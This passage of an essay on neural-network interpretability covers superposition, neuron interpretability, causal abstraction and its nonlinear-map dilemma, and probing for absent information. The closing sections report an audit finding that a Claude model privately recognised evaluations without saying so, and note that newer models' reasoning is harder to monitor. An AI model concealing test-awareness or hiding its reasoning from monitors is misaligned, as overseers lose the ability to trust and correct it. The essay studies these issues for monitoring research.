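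The example also shows why the building and reading versions need separate names. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) treats linear representation and linear accessibility as distinct assumptions. It shows that when few features are active at once, the number of features a layer can store grows exponentially with its number of neurons, and later layers can read those features easily. A very large number of superposed features can therefore be explicit by the linear test.

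On the distinct-symbol view, superposed features are as hard to classify as Joe's face and pose, because each feature has its own direction but shares its units with the others.

### Are single neurons enough?

Researchers turned to superposition partly because single neurons were hard to interpret. The standard example is a neuron in the image model InceptionV1 that responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding, because many neurons respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs.

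In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire who had helped to find the early examples, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread them. He reports that after ordinary improvements to InceptionV1's architecture, 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret, with no change in the model's size or training data. In the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" (a neuron's positive or negative activations, taken separately) have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

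Cammarata warns that these figures depend on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what counts as a single job. He attributes most of the remaining mixtures to neurons gradually expanding into related areas. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026), offers more systematic evidence. It studied a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few specialised blocks of neurons. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. Using short written descriptions of neurons, another model was 95% accurate at distinguishing passages that made a neuron fire from random text.

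inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same limit on loss to 23 models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but their number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. This does not contradict the claim that most neurons have one job. It does mean that the activity behind a single prediction can still involve far more neurons than a person could inspect.

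How explicit a neuron's variable appears also depends on whether researchers look at what activates the neuron or at what it does. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), published by Anthropic, describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that promotes the word "John" in two unrelated contexts, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron's inputs look like an arbitrary mixture, but its output is the same in both cases. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

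These findings mainly support explicitness in the distinct-symbol sense, because a neuron dedicated to one feature is a separate physical part that carries one content. They also fit Crick and Koch's idea of a detector. They add less to the case for linear decodability, since features in superposition can already be decoded linearly, though a dedicated neuron takes fewer connections to read. The findings don't show that the network's neurons have the syntax that Fodor and Pylyshyn require of symbols.

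Even if each neuron stands for one thing, many variables may have no neuron of their own. Shone and Dunlap found that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, they report that single neurons generally detect harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. One would expect this if other neurons held some of the information about harm.

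Clean neurons and superposition can also exist in the same model. The neurons in these studies read from and add to the residual stream, a shared list of activations that passes through all the layers and usually has far fewer entries than the model has neurons. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) point out in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that even perfectly interpretable components would have to communicate through this narrow channel. Their signals would overlap there, so a variable could have its own neuron and still share every entry of the residual stream with other variables.

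## Which definition do interpretability claims need?

Interpretability researchers often want to know how a network reaches its answers, as well as what information it contains. Claims about how it reaches them are the hardest to support, because many procedures produce the same answers. A common way to test these claims is causal abstraction, under which a network implements an algorithm if changing the network's activations has the same effects as changing the matching variables in the algorithm.

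*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) illustrates this with a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The participant sees two pairs of objects and judges whether both pairs show the same relation. The answer is yes if both pairs match or both differ, and no if only one pair matches. An obvious algorithm sets u to +1 if the first pair matches and −1 if it differs, sets v the same way for the second pair, and answers yes if the product of u and v is +1.

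They also built a small network for the task by hand. If 0 and 1 stand for two kinds of object, its first layer computes

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁), h₃ = max(0, x₃ − x₄), h₄ = max(0, x₄ − x₃).

The units h₁ and h₂ are both silent if the first pair matches, and one of them is active if its members differ, so together they carry u. The other two units carry v in the same way. A researcher can test whether h₁ and h₂ play the role of u with an interchange intervention. She runs the network on a base input, replaces the values of h₁ and h₂ with those they take for another input, the source, and then runs the later layers.

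| Run | Input | h₁, h₂, h₃, h₄ | u, v | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | +1, −1 | No |
| Source | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | −1, +1 | No |
| Base, with h₁ and h₂ from the source | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | −1, −1 | Yes |

The algorithm predicts this change because the product is +1 when u comes from the source and v from the base. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction.

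Trained networks rarely keep u and v in separate units. Researchers therefore use an alignment map, an invertible function that translates a layer's activations into a new list of numbers. They swap entries in this list and translate it back into activations. Distributed alignment search learns the map, usually a rotation, by adjusting it until the swaps produce the predicted outputs. Geiger and colleagues report that in a network trained on the task with pairs, no sets of units played the roles of u and v, but a rotation was enough to reveal both.

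### When the map does the multiplying

With a more powerful map, researchers can find an algorithm that the network does not seem to use. Geiger and colleagues describe another circuit for the same task. It computes the answer, uv, from all four inputs in one step and copies it to the output. A separate unit holds u, but no other unit takes it as input. The circuit has no unit for v and no step that multiplies u by v.

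Yet the pair (u, uv) converts into (u, v) without loss, because u × uv = v. Suppose the circuit's two units hold +1 and −1, which the map translates into u = +1 and v = −1. If a researcher then changes u to −1, both variables are −1, and translating back gives u = −1 and uv = +1. The output switches to yes, as the algorithm predicts. But the map did the multiplication, and changing the circuit's u unit directly would have left the output the same. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the related point that agreement under interventions does not establish where in a network each variable is represented.

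Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that the problem is general. If nothing limits the alignment map, every algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with every network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
- In every layer, some pattern of activations leads to each possible output.
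- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to give each of the algorithm's variables one of its own and leave one spare in each layer.
- The network already solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues show that transformers with random weights meet the second condition with probability 1, ignoring rounding. The third condition can fail in theory, but in practice language models seem able to produce all their outputs.

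The conditions also suggest how the proof works. Since each layer's activations determine the input, an unrestricted map can recover the input from them, compute the algorithm's variables and give each one its own entry. After a swap, the map can produce activations that lead to whatever output the algorithm predicts. By this standard, the network implements every algorithm for the task as long as it keeps a record of its input and can produce each output.

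### Aligning networks that cannot do the task

The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from data. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps of different complexity, starting with the pair-comparison task and a network with three layers of 16 units. With rotations, swap accuracy dropped substantially in the third layer, as if u and v became harder to find there. With nonlinear maps, the drop disappeared. The most complex maps reached over 80% accuracy on a network with random weights, where guessing would give about 50%.

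They then tested Pythia, a family of open language models, on short stories. In one, Juana and Kristi find a mango, Kristi gives it to someone, and the model has to supply the name "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the story named the giver first or second. Only the two larger of the four models, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, ever learned the task. But nonlinear maps aligned the algorithm perfectly with all four models before any training, and less accurately with the two smaller models after full training.

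The 410-million-parameter model starts to master the task around step 3,000 of its training. An eight-layer map was nearly perfect throughout, even before training began. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only as training went on, and a linear map came close to perfect only once training had finished. So the existence of some map that works is little evidence about the model, but the complexity of the simplest such map is informative, much like the description length of a probe.

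Another test separated the trained model from the untrained one more sharply. In the main experiment, the same names could appear in the map's training and test sentences. When Sutter and colleagues used separate sets of names, even complex maps failed on the untrained model. On the trained model, nonlinear maps were still perfect and linear maps did reasonably well. The maps' earlier success on the untrained model seems to have depended on the particular names.

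A claim that a network implements an algorithm is therefore incomplete unless the researcher specifies which maps are allowed. Specifying them is a claim about explicitness, because it limits how much computation the map may use to find a variable. With a strict limit, the test may miss variables that the network uses, but with no limit, it rules out almost no algorithms. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma.

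### Is a linear limit principled?

The best argument for linear maps is that units in the next layer can pick up a linearly coded variable in one step, because a transformer layer normalizes its input and then takes weighted sums of it. This argument is firmer than the corresponding one about neurons, because a researcher can inspect the weights. But it applies only to the weighted sums. The layer then applies nonlinear functions to them, so a network can also use a variable that no weighted sum recovers.

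Linear maps can pick out the right algorithm in at least some cases where it is known. Sutter and colleagues used a task of the form "(p and q) or (q and r)", where p, q and r each say that two lists of numbers are equal. One algorithm first computes "p and q" and "q and r", while another first computes "q" and "p or r". The researchers trained a network to use the first algorithm. At the layer where it did so, linear maps scored almost perfectly for that algorithm and about 75% for the other, while nonlinear maps scored nearly the same for both. However, the training method had put the variables in separate sets of neurons, so the encoding suited linear maps by design.

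Linearity is often a working assumption. Lee and colleagues found that a substantial share of papers invoking the linear representation hypothesis use it mainly to justify linear tools.

Geiger and colleagues reply to the theorem by separating implementation from explanation. They accept that an unrestricted map shows implementation in a minimal sense, since it lets a researcher control every variable in the algorithm. But they doubt that it explains much. We usually want to predict what a network will do with untried inputs or after further training, and a map that doesn't reflect how the network works is unlikely to help. They cite a study by Huang and colleagues in which variables found with linear maps helped predict a model's behaviour on variants of a task, such as a question about prices with the currency changed.

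This reply seems right. The test with new names supports it, because that test distinguished a trained model from an untrained one without requiring linearity. On this view, linear maps are justified by how well they predict, and other networks or tasks may need a different limit on the maps.

### Spurious features in linear maps

A linear limit does not remove the problem entirely. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) considers a language model in which one direction registers the gender of a sentence's subject and another controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. The model never uses gender to choose the verb.

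Suppose the value along the first direction, g, is −2 for a man and 2 for a woman. The value along the second, n, is −1 for any singular subject, and the verb is plural if n is above 0. A linear map can mix the two into s = n + g and d = n − g, which turns the axes by 45° and rescales them.

| Run | g | n | s | d | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The man" | −2 | −1 | −3 | 1 | is |
| "The woman" | 2 | −1 | 1 | −3 | is |
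| "The man", with s from "The woman" | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | are |

Swapping s makes the verb plural only because the map carries a difference in g over to n, but the result looks as though the model chose verbs by gender. Sutter, Yao and colleagues call a combination like s a parasite feature, and found this one in Pythia 1B using maps slightly more flexible than rotations.

*Parasite Features* also examines an algorithm that researchers have proposed, whereas no researcher would propose the previous one. Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy, possibly by using a variable for carrying the one. If so, replacing the carry value in 27 + 64 with the one from 18 + 11, which has no carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations could not align this variable with the model, but the slightly more flexible maps could. However, one direction separated sums with a carry from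 sums without, and a second direction, at right angles to the first, changed the answer. Removing both lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random pairs of directions left it at 99.1% on average. The model therefore seems to add without relying on this feature, although networks can sometimes compensate for removed parts.

For real subject-verb agreement, the activations from unaltered prompts already lay in the region that produces the right verb, and the two directions were not perpendicular. Checking where these activations lie can therefore expose some false alignments.

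Researchers dispute whether such alignments are always false. In 2024 Makelov and colleagues described a similar illusion that combines a direction that later layers ignore with one that is normally inactive. Wu and colleagues replied that a faithful representation may also lie partly along directions that later layers ignore. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) accordingly distinguishes between harmless and pernicious departures from a network's normal activity. The objection in *Parasite Features* is instead that the two directions have no causal connection when the network runs normally.

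A tighter limit on the map might also help. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) defines representations using linear maps that cannot lengthen a vector, so they cannot amplify a faint difference until it changes the output. This would exclude some parasite features but not all, because *Parasite Features* proves that rotations, which do not lengthen vectors, can also produce them under stricter conditions.

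### What five kinds of claim require

Most interpretability claims are more modest than "the network implements this algorithm". Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, describe what a researcher must do to get from a measurement to a mechanism. She must first treat her choice of object, such as a neuron or a circuit, as a hypothesis. Then she must show that the network uses the information, identify the role it plays, work out how the roles fit together, and find what stays the same across conditions or networks. Each of these inferences also depends on the measurement method.

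The definition of explicitness that a claim needs depends mostly on who or what is supposed to read the information.

| Claim | Consumer | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| A variable can be detected from outside | The researcher's decoder | Success on new inputs with a stated decoder |
| It is available to the next layer | Units in the next layer | A weighted sum recovers it, and the layer's connections can carry it |
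| The network computes with it | Whatever later stages produce the behaviour | Interventions with a limited map, and checks on ordinary runs |
| The network lacks it | Any decoder whatever | Proof that the activations do not depend on it |
| The network knows something it does not say | The processes that guide behaviour, as opposed to those that produce statements | Signs that it affects behaviour, and a suitable question that fails to elicit it |

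The least demanding claim is that an outside observer can detect information in a model. For example, Hu and colleagues cite a finding that language models encode linguistic properties that their training task does not require. Usable information is the natural measure for such claims because researchers must specify the decoders when they use it.

Linear decodability is close to the right definition for availability to the next layer. The carry in Llama 3.1 8B passes this test, because a weighted sum of the activations distinguishes additions with a carry from additions without one. As with neurons, though, researchers also need to check the connections. *Parasite Features* describes a hypothetical neuron, added to a language model, that records the subject's gender but has no outgoing weights. A linear probe would read gender from the layer without error, although no later unit could receive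 it. In an artificial network, researchers can inspect the weights to see whether a path exists.

### Does the network compute with it?

The interventions on Othello-GPT are a good example of evidence that a network uses a variable. But even a successful intervention may leave the variable's role unclear. Hu and colleagues give the example of zebra finches. Briefly silencing a certain brain region disrupts their singing at once, but the birds soon recover after permanent damage to the same region. The sudden silencing probably disturbed circuits further along. Similarly, when researchers remove an attention head from a language model, later parts of the model can partly compensate, to a degree that varies with the input. Researchers therefore can't conclude from a large effect that a component performs a particular operation, or from a small one that the network never uses it.

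Researchers can go further by stating which operation they think a model uses and deriving predictions that a rival account would not make. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) argues that Llama uses base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts. If a model found the month three months after November by ordinary addition, it would compute 11 + 3 = 14 and then convert 14 to February. Swapping this intermediate sum with the one from another question should then change the model's answer. A model that instead rotated around a circle of months would never represent 14, so it would have no such sum to swap.

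A network's mistakes provide another test of what its states represent. Geiger and colleagues follow the philosophical view that a state represents something only if it can also misrepresent it. Suppose a network that compares pairs sometimes gives a wrong answer. If a state represents "the first pair matches", then on some of those trials it should indicate a match when the objects differ, and correcting it should correct the answer. A variable that is right whenever the network is wrong probably does not affect the answer.

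### When is information absent?

Lee and colleagues list a result from Merullo and colleagues under the heading "Representation not found". In the models GPT-J and OLMo 7B, Merullo's team found linear representations of relations that are common in training text, such as that between a country and its capital, but not of rarer relations, such as that between a company and its chief executive. But the models might still encode information about chief executives nonlinearly, as Othello-GPT does with the colour of each disc.

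More powerful methods can fail as well. For the task with pairs, Sutter and colleagues tested an algorithm that first copies the first object, a list of four numbers, into a variable. No map they tried did better than about 50% on new inputs. Their nonlinear map could memorise a set of 1,000 interventions, but when trained on 1.28 million, it stayed at 55% or below even on those. When they ran 1.28 million random inputs through the network, no two produced the same activations, so every layer still carried information about the first object. But the network gave some inputs very similar activations. In the third layer, the closest activations for inputs that shared the values of u and v were about 0.0003 apart, compared with about 0.015 for inputs that differed in either.

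To show that information about a variable is absent, a researcher has to show that the activations do not depend on that variable at all. The architecture sometimes guarantees this. In a standard language model, the activations at one word depend only on that word and the ones before it, so they carry no information about the rest of the text beyond what those words make predictable. Complete absence is much less likely for text the model has already processed, because transformers rarely map two inputs to the same activations. A failed linear probe shows that weighted sums of the activations at that layer recover little about the variable, but it does not show that the network lacks the information.

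This matters most when absence would be reassuring, for instance when a probe finds no sign that a model has recognised a safety test.

### Knowing without saying

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that an audit of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 before its release found cases where the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so.

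A claim like this combines two definitions. "Does not say" concerns reportable knowledge. "Knows" requires more than a decodable trace, because test scenarios may have a recognisable style, and a model could register that style without representing that the conversation is a test. Dienes and Perner's distinction between representing a property and representing a fact applies here. The best evidence would be that changing the internal state changes the model's behaviour in ways that make sense if it represents the conversation as a test.

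A model may also be able to report information that it doesn't mention unprompted. For example, a model that never mentions a test may readily say it recognised one when asked. As with people who learn artificial grammars, a failure to report something is weak evidence of inability if nobody asked a suitable question.

Such cases may become more common. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anyone who reads only what such models write will miss more of their reasoning.

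### Tools that translate activations into text

The audit of Claude Opus 4.6 used natural language autoencoders. Each consists of two language models that start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer turns an activation into a written description, and the reconstructor turns the description back into an activation. Training rewards the pair for reproducing the original activation accurately, but does not explicitly reward descriptions for being faithful or even readable.

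The verbalizer is a decoder that can use as much computation as the model it describes. If it writes that a user is probably a nurse, the model may have represented the user's occupation, or it may have represented only a mention of night shifts and patients, from which the verbalizer inferred the occupation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions reveal traits such as a user's gender or occupation. Because these traits can be inferred from the context, the descriptions alone cannot show whether the model represented them or the verbalizer inferred them.

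Accurate reconstruction does not show that a description matches what the activation encodes either. The reconstructor is also a capable language model, so it might infer "nurse" from a description that mentions only night shifts. Or it might rebuild an activation that encodes only night shifts from a description that adds a correct guess about the user's job.

In published tests on three Claude models, the descriptions became more informative as training went on. The researchers checked their audit findings against other interpretability methods and by varying the prompts. In a separate benchmark, AI agents investigated a deliberately misaligned model. Agents with access to the descriptions did better than the baselines, and could succeed even without seeing the model's training data. These results show that the tool is useful and that some of its findings hold up, but not how much of any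 particular description the verbalizer inferred on its own.

The experiments on random networks suggest a more direct control, which is to apply the verbalizer to activations from an early layer, before the model could have made the inference. If the description still contained the conclusion, the verbalizer must have supplied it. Finding the conclusion only at a later layer would be better evidence that the model had inferred it, though the later layer might just have made the clues easier to read.

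Another check is to compare the text with a simpler readout. Anthropic's Jacobian lens uses a single linear map at each layer to read out the concepts a model represents. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version, still with one linear map per layer, that more reliably brings out the intermediate variables a model uses in its reasoning. A linear map has little capacity to infer an occupation from a list of clues, so a concept that appears in both the text and the lens readout is more likely to be explicit in the activations. The lens will miss concepts that the model encodes nonlinearly, so a concept's absence from its readout is only weak evidence that the activations don't encode it.

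According to Lindsey, Anthropic's interpretability team has found it difficult to fully explain a model's mechanisms, but translating activations into text is proving tractable. The company now runs monitors based on these tools in production, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A monitor needs only the first kind of claim, detection from outside. If it correctly flags a model that is hiding something, it does not matter whether the model or the verbalizer drew the conclusion from the clues. The difference does matter when the team investigates why a model misbehaved, because a conclusion that only the verbalizer drew cannot have caused the model's behaviour.
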